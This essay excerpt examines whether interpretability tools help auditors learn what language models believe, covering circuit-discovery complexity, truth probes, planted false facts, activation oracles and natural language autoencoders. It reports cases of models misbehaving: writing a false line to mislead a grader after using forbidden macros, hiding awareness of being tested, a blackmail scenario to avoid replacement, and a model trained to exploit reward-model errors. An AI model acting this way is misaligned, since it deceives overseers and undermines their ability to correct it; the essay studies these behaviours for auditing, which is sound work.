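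Lewis's Method 3 considers every complete solution and keeps the best. Even a tiny version of it is out of reach. Suppose the auditor considers only 20 propositions and allows 11 credences in each: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The number of candidate belief systems is

$$11^{20} \approx 7 \times 10^{20}.$$

A computer that scored a billion of these combinations every second would take about 21,000 years to score them all. If the auditor also allows 11 strengths of desire for each proposition, the number of combinations rises to $11^{40}$, or about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$. These figures cover only 20 propositions, and Karl surely has more than 20 beliefs about his kitchen alone.

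If anything, these figures are too low. Rationalization uses conditional credences, such as how likely the bus is to stop if Karl raises his arm, and 20 separate credences don't determine the conditional ones. For 20 logically independent propositions, a full set of credences needs a number for each of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations of true and false. To test even one candidate against everything a network would do, the auditor would again have to cover all $10^{500}$ prompts.

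A long list of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, though. A teacher can arrange 20 exam scripts in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ different orders, but she needs fewer than 100 comparisons to put them in alphabetical order. If the auditor could settle each credence separately, $20 \times 11 = 220$ tests would be enough. Often she can't, as the umbrella example shows. Karl's behaviour is evidence about his credence in rain only in combination with how much he minds getting wet, so she has to test combinations. The difficulty then depends on whether she can find the right combination without testing them all.

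### Hard problems and quick checks

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, $n$. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of $n$, and computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if it has such an algorithm. For $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

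In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) gives an example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. He imagines that Mark Zuckerberg asks an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, which mathematicians call a clique. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But if someone gives the employee a list of 300 names, she can quickly check it by looking up the 44,850 pairs.

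NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, and P is the class of those we can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Finding cliques is NP-complete, and so are tens of thousands of other problems. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. Most computer scientists believe that none do, meaning that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

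Checking that even a single candidate interpretation is consistent can take a lot of computation. Suppose the candidate attributes several hundred beliefs to the network, each with three alternatives, such as "the key is in the drawer, or Tom has it, or Ann has it" and "Tom doesn't have it, or he is at home, or he is on the train." To find out whether all these beliefs could be true together, the auditor has to solve an instance of satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Lewis credited people with only a modicum of rationality, so an interpreter need not demand perfect consistency, but then the principles have to specify how much inconsistency to allow.

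NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no algorithm is fast on every input, but that does not settle how many inputs are difficult. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) gives the example of a travelling salesperson who wants a short route through a list of cities. The problem is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the salesperson can go round it. If a few lie inside the circle, the problem is still fairly easy.

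NP-hardness also concerns how running time grows with the size of the network, so it implies nothing about one particular network of a fixed size. For any single network, a short program exists that prints the right answer to a given yes-or-no question about it, but we don't know whether that is the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no".

When an exact answer would take too much computation, people often settle for an approximate one. The salesperson might accept a route at most 10% longer than the best, and for some hard problems a fast algorithm can guarantee an answer that close to the best. It is less clear what approximation an auditor should accept. A description of a mechanism that is 10% longer than necessary does little harm, but an interpretation that gets 95% of a network's beliefs right could be wrong about the only belief the auditor cares about.

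### From actions back to goals and beliefs

Nobody has written down Lewis's whole problem precisely enough to determine its complexity. Researchers have formalized smaller parts of it.

One part of working out an interpretation is inverse planning, in which an observer infers the goals that would explain someone's actions. *Temporally extended goal recognition in fully observable non-deterministic domain models* describes an influential method by Ramirez and Geffner. For each candidate goal, a program computes one plan that includes the observed actions and one that does not. The more efficient the first plan is relative to the second, the more probable the goal. If a woman walks past the bakery towards the station, the bakery becomes an unlikely destination because she would have to turn back.

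This takes two runs of a planning program for each candidate goal, so ten candidates need 20 runs. But the method needs a list of candidates, and if the woman might want any combination of 30 things, the list has $2^{30}$ entries, more than a billion. The program also plans from an accurate map, so it would misjudge a woman who wrongly believed the bakery had moved. An interpreter who also has to infer her map must again test combinations of beliefs and desires.

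Van de Pol and her colleagues studied another part of the task, keeping track of what people believe about each other's beliefs. Their model starts with a description of which situations each person considers possible. A series of events then changes the facts or what people know, and the problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Ayla thinks Murat believes in unicorns" is true at the end. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more. Limiting how deeply the beliefs are nested does not by itself make the problem tractable, although many psychologists had blamed the difficulty on higher-order beliefs, such as beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

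This task is in one respect easier than Lewis's, because the reasoner is told at the start what everyone believes. Yet people seem to do both tasks all day without much trouble. Van de Pol and colleagues infer from this that an intractable model of a human ability probably covers many cases that people never manage in real life. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) tries to explain people's speed by fixed-parameter tractability. A problem has this property if we can confine the explosive growth in computing time to some quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of cities inside the circle. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) similarly suggest that features of a situation make everyday communication tractable.

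Anyone can quickly guess what a stranger at a bus stop wants, because people there want only a few things. An auditor has no such short list for a network, at least until she has studied many networks like it.

### Questions about circuits

An auditor with full access can also look for mechanisms inside the network. The most thorough study of how much computation this takes is *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). It follows 2020 work in which Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared neural networks with simpler models by how hard it is to explain their decisions in terms of the input, for instance by finding the fewest input features that guarantee a decision. Adolfi and colleagues instead studied explanations in terms of the neurons inside the network.

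They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which make up the feed-forward components of a transformer. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's final output is 0 or 1. A circuit is a subset of the neurons and the connections among them. Researchers hope that small circuits account for many of a network's abilities, because they could then study those circuits instead of the whole network.

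The table gives the main results. In the middle column, the auditor asks about a specific input or list of inputs, and in the last column she wants an answer that holds for every possible input.

| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most $u$ neurons reproduce the network's output alone? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
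| Can fixing at most $u$ neurons at a chosen value change it? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying at most $k$ neurons' activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some $k$ neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
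| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains a known breaking point? | polynomial time | open |

(A problem is in coNP if we can quickly check the evidence for a "no", such as a set of neurons whose removal does change the output.)

The proof for the first question turns the search for a clique into a search for a circuit. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and two more for input and output. For example, suppose that a friendship neuron switches on only if both friends' neurons are on, and that the output is 1 only if at least three friendship neurons are on. A circuit of at most eight neurons that still outputs 1 has room for six besides the input and output, and at least three of those must be friendship neurons. That leaves room for at most three people, and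 three people can have three friendships among them only if they all know each other. So a circuit this small exists exactly when there is a clique of three. For Zuckerberg's clique, the limit would be 45,152 neurons. Anyone with a fast method of finding such circuits in every network could therefore find cliques fast.

If an auditor wants a circuit that works for one input, she can check a proposed circuit by running it on that input. If she wants one that works for every input, checking is also hard, since a network that takes 100 binary values has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible inputs. Deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every case is a $\Sigma_2^p$ problem. Computer scientists believe that these problems are harder than those in NP, though they have not proved it. Adolfi and colleagues established this gap between the one-input and every-input problems for sufficient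 circuits, and they conjecture that it exists for their other questions. They think it partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a researcher's test sentences but not on others.

Shallow networks don't make the search easy. The network in the example has only four layers, however many people it represents. More generally, Adolfi and colleagues asked whether the questions are fixed-parameter tractable, which requires an algorithm that runs in time

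$$f(k) \cdot n^c,$$

where $k$ is the quantity that stays small, $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow as fast as it likes. If $k = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, then $2^k \cdot n$ is about ten million, while $n^k$ is $10^{40}$. For sufficient circuits, they showed that the problem is hard in this sense (W[1]-hard) even when the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the sizes of the weights and biases, and the size of the circuit are all small. The question about surviving removals is an exception. If the given group contains only 20 neurons, an auditor can try all of its roughly one million subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

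Approximation does not help much either. For the search versions of the first five questions, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, and schemes that get as close to the best answer as we like given more time. They also ruled out probabilistic algorithms that are wrong on only a few inputs, that are right with high probability on each input, or that are always right but only usually fast. These results do not rule out a fast algorithm that, say, never returns a circuit more than ten times larger than necessary.

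### The questions that are easy

The auditor can easily find neurons that respond to a particular concept. For rain, for example, she collects sentences about rain and sentences about other things, runs the network on all of them, and keeps every neuron whose activation is above a threshold for the rain sentences and below it for the others. With 1,000 sentences of each type, this takes 2,000 runs. She still can't be certain how those neurons respond to sentences she did not include.

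Adolfi and colleagues also proposed a more modest goal than the smallest circuit, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron that the auditor knows it needs. Suppose she lists a million neurons and imagines deleting them in order. The output is right before she deletes any and wrong after she has deleted them all, so the deletion of some neuron on the list must change it from right to wrong. To find that neuron, she deletes the first half of the list and checks the output. If it is still right, the change happens in the second half, and otherwise in the first. She keeps halving the list in this way and finds the neuron after about 20 checks. That neuron and all those after it on the list form a quasi-minimal circuit, which may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

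*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality using a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $0$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The network combines all six with $\oplus$, and the repeated terms cancel, so its output is always $x_2$.

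The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, because the output is wrong without the first. The first three are *locally* minimal because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ does not. The second and fourth are *subset*-minimal, since no smaller part of that pair works. The first component alone is the smallest circuit. An auditor who found only the pair would conclude that the network works out $x_2$ from $x_1$ and whether the two inputs differ, and she would miss the component that copies $x_2$. With a million components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 20 checks, but Hadad and colleagues' method for finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of a trillion.

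### How far these are questions about belief

None of these results shows that interpreting a network in Lewis's sense is NP-hard. Lewis assigned beliefs to a whole system on the basis of its causal role, and his principles do not require finding the smallest mechanism behind a belief. If a network reliably treats Paris as the capital of France, an interpreter can ascribe that belief to it even if half the network is involved. An auditor who has the smallest circuit that produces "Paris" would also still need principles for deciding whether it reflects a belief, a guess or a habit of speech.

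The questions overlap where auditors use internal evidence to support an interpretation. To test Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, for example, an auditor changes a representation and checks whether the network's choices change to match. Each test takes a couple of runs if the auditor already has a candidate representation, but finding a small set of neurons to change is NP-complete. Concept-selective neurons, such as the one whose activation rises with dark clouds, are easy to find.

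The questions that take a lot of computation to answer tend to be about everything a network might do or every part of it that might be involved. Suppose an auditor has found neurons that represent whether the network is being tested, and wants to know whether removing them would stop it from behaving differently in tests. She has to rule out the possibility that another circuit does the same job, including on prompts she has not tried. Finding enough evidence that a network has some belief may take little computation, even when finding enough evidence that it has no hidden belief takes a lot. Lewis's full problem is probably no easier than these, though this is a guess that has not been proved.

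### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hardness results are only as secure as their assumptions, and in October 2026 computer scientists lost an important one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition lists at most three possibilities. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$. On October 26, OpenAI released an algorithm that takes time

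$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

and Anthropic independently released another. As $n$ grows, this exponent falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, so the hypothesis is false.

P versus NP remains open. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's large release of results earlier that month did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, and that the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far from polynomial time. The entries in the table are therefore unchanged. Finding a small sufficient circuit has been proved NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network.

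The parameterized results rely on a different assumption, $\mathrm{FPT} \neq \mathrm{W}[1]$, which means that no fixed-parameter algorithm finds cliques of size $k$. As Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so anyone who accepted the hypothesis had a reason to accept the assumption. The refutation of the hypothesis removes that reason. It also refutes a related assumption about a smaller class, M[1], but nobody has derived a fast algorithm for cliques from it. The claims of Adolfi and colleagues about depth and circuit size therefore still depend on the assumption they stated, which now has one less argument in its favour.

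The failure of the hypothesis most weakens claims about exact running times. For example, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm could find cliques of size $k$ in time $f(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, for any computable function $f$, so none could be much faster than trying every group of $k$ vertices. An auditor can no longer use the hypothesis to estimate how long the search for a circuit must take, although, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if we instead assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis rules out solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, for instance, but the new algorithms are not that fast.

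A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to be practical. Suppose we could solve 3-SAT in $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. With 10,000 variables, that would be $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ steps, and a billion computers each taking a billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The Satisfiability Hypothesis would rule out even an algorithm this fast. If we put $n = 10{,}000$ into the new formula, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the unknown constant, the exponent is slightly more than 10,000, which is no better than trying every assignment. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even after improvements, the proven bound for general 3-SAT beats the best known methods only from about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits.

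The new running time does not carry over to every NP-complete problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that it does for some well-known graph problems, but that others, such as those whose solutions must be connected, have no evident translation into 3-SAT with few enough variables. Searching for circuits raises a similar problem. In a network with two layers of 500 neurons, an auditor could try every subset of the 1,000 neurons in $2^{1000}$ runs. A straightforward translation into 3-SAT needs at least one variable for each of the 250,000 connections, so the new algorithm would be faster than trying every subset only if it cut the exponent to less than a 250th of the number of variables.

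The month's other results were mixed. Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, counted three of his favourite hardness assumptions that AI systems had refuted and one that they had proved. The one they proved was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximation is NP-hard. Two of the refuted assumptions concerned small savings on problems that already had fast algorithms, so refuting them is weak evidence about P versus NP. But researchers believed all three largely because many clever people had failed to refute them, and part of the case for $\mathrm{FPT} \neq \mathrm{W}[1]$ is that people have failed to refute it too.

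### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in hardness proofs encode puzzles about cliques, which no developer trains a language model to do. A defender of premise 5 can reasonably object that trained networks may be easier cases, like cities on a circle. Fortnow thinks that even if P ≠ NP, programs could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Programs that solve satisfiability already do well on many large practical problems, and he expects that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the standard technique those programs use.

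Adolfi and colleagues anticipate the objection and defend worst-case analysis as a sensible place to start when we know so little about the problem. They say that hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Their NP-completeness results offer some practical help, because an auditor can translate questions about given inputs into satisfiability problems and run well-tested solvers on them. They also recommend looking for quantities that stay small in real networks, designing easier questions that still give useful answers, and working with larger units than neurons. They grant that trained networks might have helpful structure, such as redundancy. If many circuits can do the same job, a search is more likely to find one, but the auditor may then have to choose between them as competing explanations.

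On balance, they think the evidence is against such a helpful structure, because existing search methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that fail outside the test set. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, so different methods could return different circuits even if searching required no computation. The disagreement may show that there are many right answers rather than that an answer is hard to find.

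Heuristics, which are search methods without guarantees, do often find something useful. A well-known one, ACDC, removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Since ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it succeeds when a quasi-minimal circuit is good enough. *MechRL* (2026) reports a system that learned a single search procedure by trial and error. The procedure recovered faithful circuits for twelve behaviours, and also for behaviours that were not in its training, without a new search for each. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding that a popular method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. An auditor can use such a circuit to predict or change what the network does on similar prompts, but she should hesitate to treat it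 as *the* mechanism behind a belief.

Some researchers prefer guarantees to speed. Hadad and colleagues give a circuit and the full network the same input, and use a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount across a whole range of inputs. In their experiments on vision models, circuits found by sampling-based methods stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input. The method does not yet offer much help in auditing a large language model, because each check can take a lot of computation and the experiments used standard test models from verification research.

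Questions about every possible input can be practical to answer when a system has a known structure. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proved that checking whether a system can do without one part of its input is coNP-complete in general, then carried out this kind of check on a program that recognizes digits. The program looks at 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to preserve all its decisions. Over all $4^{16}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, it needed 15. The program was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives one answer for each box, so Simas could compare the boxes instead of running the program on every input. Nobody has found a comparable division of the inputs to a language model.

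Whether premise 5 holds depends on the network and on what the auditor wants to know. She often has enough computing power to test a particular hypothesis about a particular belief, especially with automated tools, but if P ≠ NP, no efficient method is guaranteed to answer the harder questions for every network. Ordinary training may rarely produce the difficult cases, but someone could build one deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour in some networks so that nobody with realistic computing power could find it, even with the weights. An auditor who suspects this would do better to ask for the network's training records than to keep searching the weights.

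## What looking inside has added in practice

If the argument from full access is sound, an auditor who can read a network's activations should learn more about its beliefs than one who can only talk to it. Researchers usually test this by giving a network a belief or habit and checking which auditors can find it. Internal tools have sometimes revealed what conversation did not, but in the largest comparison so far, the most successful auditors used no internal information.

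### Probes for truth

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off a network's activations. To build a probe for truth, they take sentences that they know to be true or false, run the network on each, and save the activations from one layer. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", with the label "true", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", with the label "false". The probe gets the activations and the labels, but never the sentences. If $x$ is the activation vector for a sentence, a simple probe computes

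$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the numbers in $w$ and $b$ until the result is close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. The researchers then try the probe on new sentences. If it does well, they infer that the layer contains information about truth.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported success with a classifier of this general type. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that it failed on negated sentences such as "China is not bigger than the Vatican", so it was not detecting truth in general.

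Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. They found that language models represent truth along two directions. One, $t_G$, works the same way for all sentences, while the other, $t_P$, reverses for negated ones. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let $q$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. If we ignore everything else in the activation,

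$$x = \tau\, t_G + \tau q\, t_P.$$

Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. True affirmative sentences then have the activation (1, 2) and false ones (−1, −2), so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences might learn $w = (1, 2)$. It gives a true affirmative sentence a score of 1 + 4 = 5. But a true negated sentence has the activation (1, −2) and gets 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe labels it false. A probe that uses only $t_G$ gives both sentences a score of 1. Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction, $t_G$, also works on topics that weren't in the training data.

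Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had similar success with large models. They could also make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, by changing its activations. Probes now come much closer than they did in 2023 to meeting two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief (accuracy and uniformity). It is less clear whether models generally use what the probes find.

It is also hard to be sure that a probe has found truth and not something that usually goes with it. Friedman and Duede suggest "being widely believed by experts" as an alternative that would fit most of the same labels. How well a probe works can also depend heavily on the concept researchers look for. In a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, simple probes did poorly when researchers described the squares in their own terms, as black or white, but did well when they asked which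 squares belonged to the player about to move. The information was in the network both times.

### Facts that researchers plant

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make the language model Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 falsehoods. Some were plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

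One study compared three ways of planting a false fact in a model. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was editing particular weights. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the false claim were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

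Then they tested how deeply the models held the planted beliefs. One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the real 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the instruction and models trained on documents both used the planted falsehoods in such tasks, but editing the weights worked badly.

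Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a falsehood either through an instruction or through training on documents. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns. Models with only an instruction often gave up the falsehood, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent of it. In a separate test, giving a document-trained model up to 1,200 tokens to think did not consistently weaken the belief either.

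The researchers also trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. For most kinds of falsehood, the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood came from an instruction or from documents. The probe therefore did not distinguish these two sources, although four turns of argument did.

Slocum and colleagues found more with a stricter probe. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not planted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, then tested it on that topic. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, including many planted through documents. They missed all the document-planted falsehoods about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about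 earlier events.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a model can represent two claims differently without disbelieving either, so the internal evidence may not reveal a doubt that behaviour hides, even though it seems to. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that. Planting true facts as well was meant to rule out such explanations, but it could not rule out all of them.

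Behaviour was not always consistent either. The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage stating that law, it identified the law as false. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have attributed a much simpler state of mind to the model.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise in which researchers train a model to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of the prompt. This works better than an ordinary instruction, but the model still abandons these beliefs in long arguments, more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact do. Again, the researchers could tell a shallow belief from a deep one by arguing with the model.

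### Readers that describe activations in English

A probe tests only for what its designers chose to look for. Researchers have developed more open-ended tools, many of which rely on sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the entries features and label each one by studying the texts that activate it.

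An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw one, researchers replace parts of the network with substitutes that imitate them but have far fewer active units. They estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones and discard the weak links. To check the graph, they suppress a feature in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

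Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a different approach and trained language models to answer questions about activations. An auditor records an activation vector $v$ from the model she is studying and types a question to the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder in front of it. At an early layer of the oracle, a program adds $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

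$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle then answers in English. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Depending on the example, it had to identify the instructions a model had received, classify a text, or predict the words around the place where the activation came from.

The oracle was tested on models that did not reveal certain information. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method. On another task, in which a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best methods without internal access on two of three such tasks.

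The oracle did much worse than direct questioning when the model was not concealing information. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations for a sentence containing only a person's name. It identified attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models got over 80% right when the researchers asked them directly. The oracle also often guesses, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

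Even when an oracle answers correctly, it may have reconstructed the nearby text from the activation and answered from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. An auditor could then have learned as much by reading the transcript. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), internal access gives a monitor an advantage only where the activations contain something that the input does not, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. The tests with secret words therefore matter more than those in which the oracle judges the mood of a film review.

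### Checking a description by reversing it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for most of what a network represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem with two models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of English. The second receives only the English and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to the original, so nobody has to say what the right description is. The researchers measure success by

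$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

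In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An auditor with only the transcript could not have told whether the model had planned to deceive or had merely registered the discrepancy, though varying the sum might have given her some evidence.

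The descriptions contain many false details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records may quote a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions at several neighbouring words. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims.

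*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains why reconstruction is a weak check. If two descriptions lead to the same reconstructed activation, training does not favor the true one, so a description can include false details without penalty. A description can also identify an activation without saying much about it, as a passport number identifies a traveller. A program could use an early system's descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

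*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more demanding check. The researchers took English essays by people with nine different native languages. They asked a model in 32 different ways to name the writer's native language, giving it either the essay or only descriptions of its activations. If the model does better with the descriptions, they have revealed something that it could not or would not report from the essay.

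Changing the network's activations provides stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A text description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the couplet stopped ending in "rabbit" and most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

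### What a model takes its situation to be

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for cases where a model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Some of this work was part of Anthropic's pre-release assessments of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives an example in which the instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not, without explaining why. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader. An auditor with only the program could see that the line was false, but not whether the model had anyone in mind when writing it.

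The study of Opus 4.6 was more systematic. It sampled 50 random words from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This happened in two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both times because the user was designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

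These figures are rough. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so the evaluations only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary conversations. The method also missed obvious cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the possibility of a test came up more often in the model's output than in the descriptions.

Nobody can look up whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measurement of that belief changed when the belief should have. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The measured awareness also rose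 and fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track something like a credence in being tested, but it does not give the size of that credence. An awareness rate of 20%, for example, does not mean a credence of 0.2. The researchers acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might also work. They prefer the descriptions because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions and relies on its honesty. These are sensible reasons, but they don't show that the descriptions are more accurate.

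### Auditors with and without internal access

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it had learned would score well with a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know this tried to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

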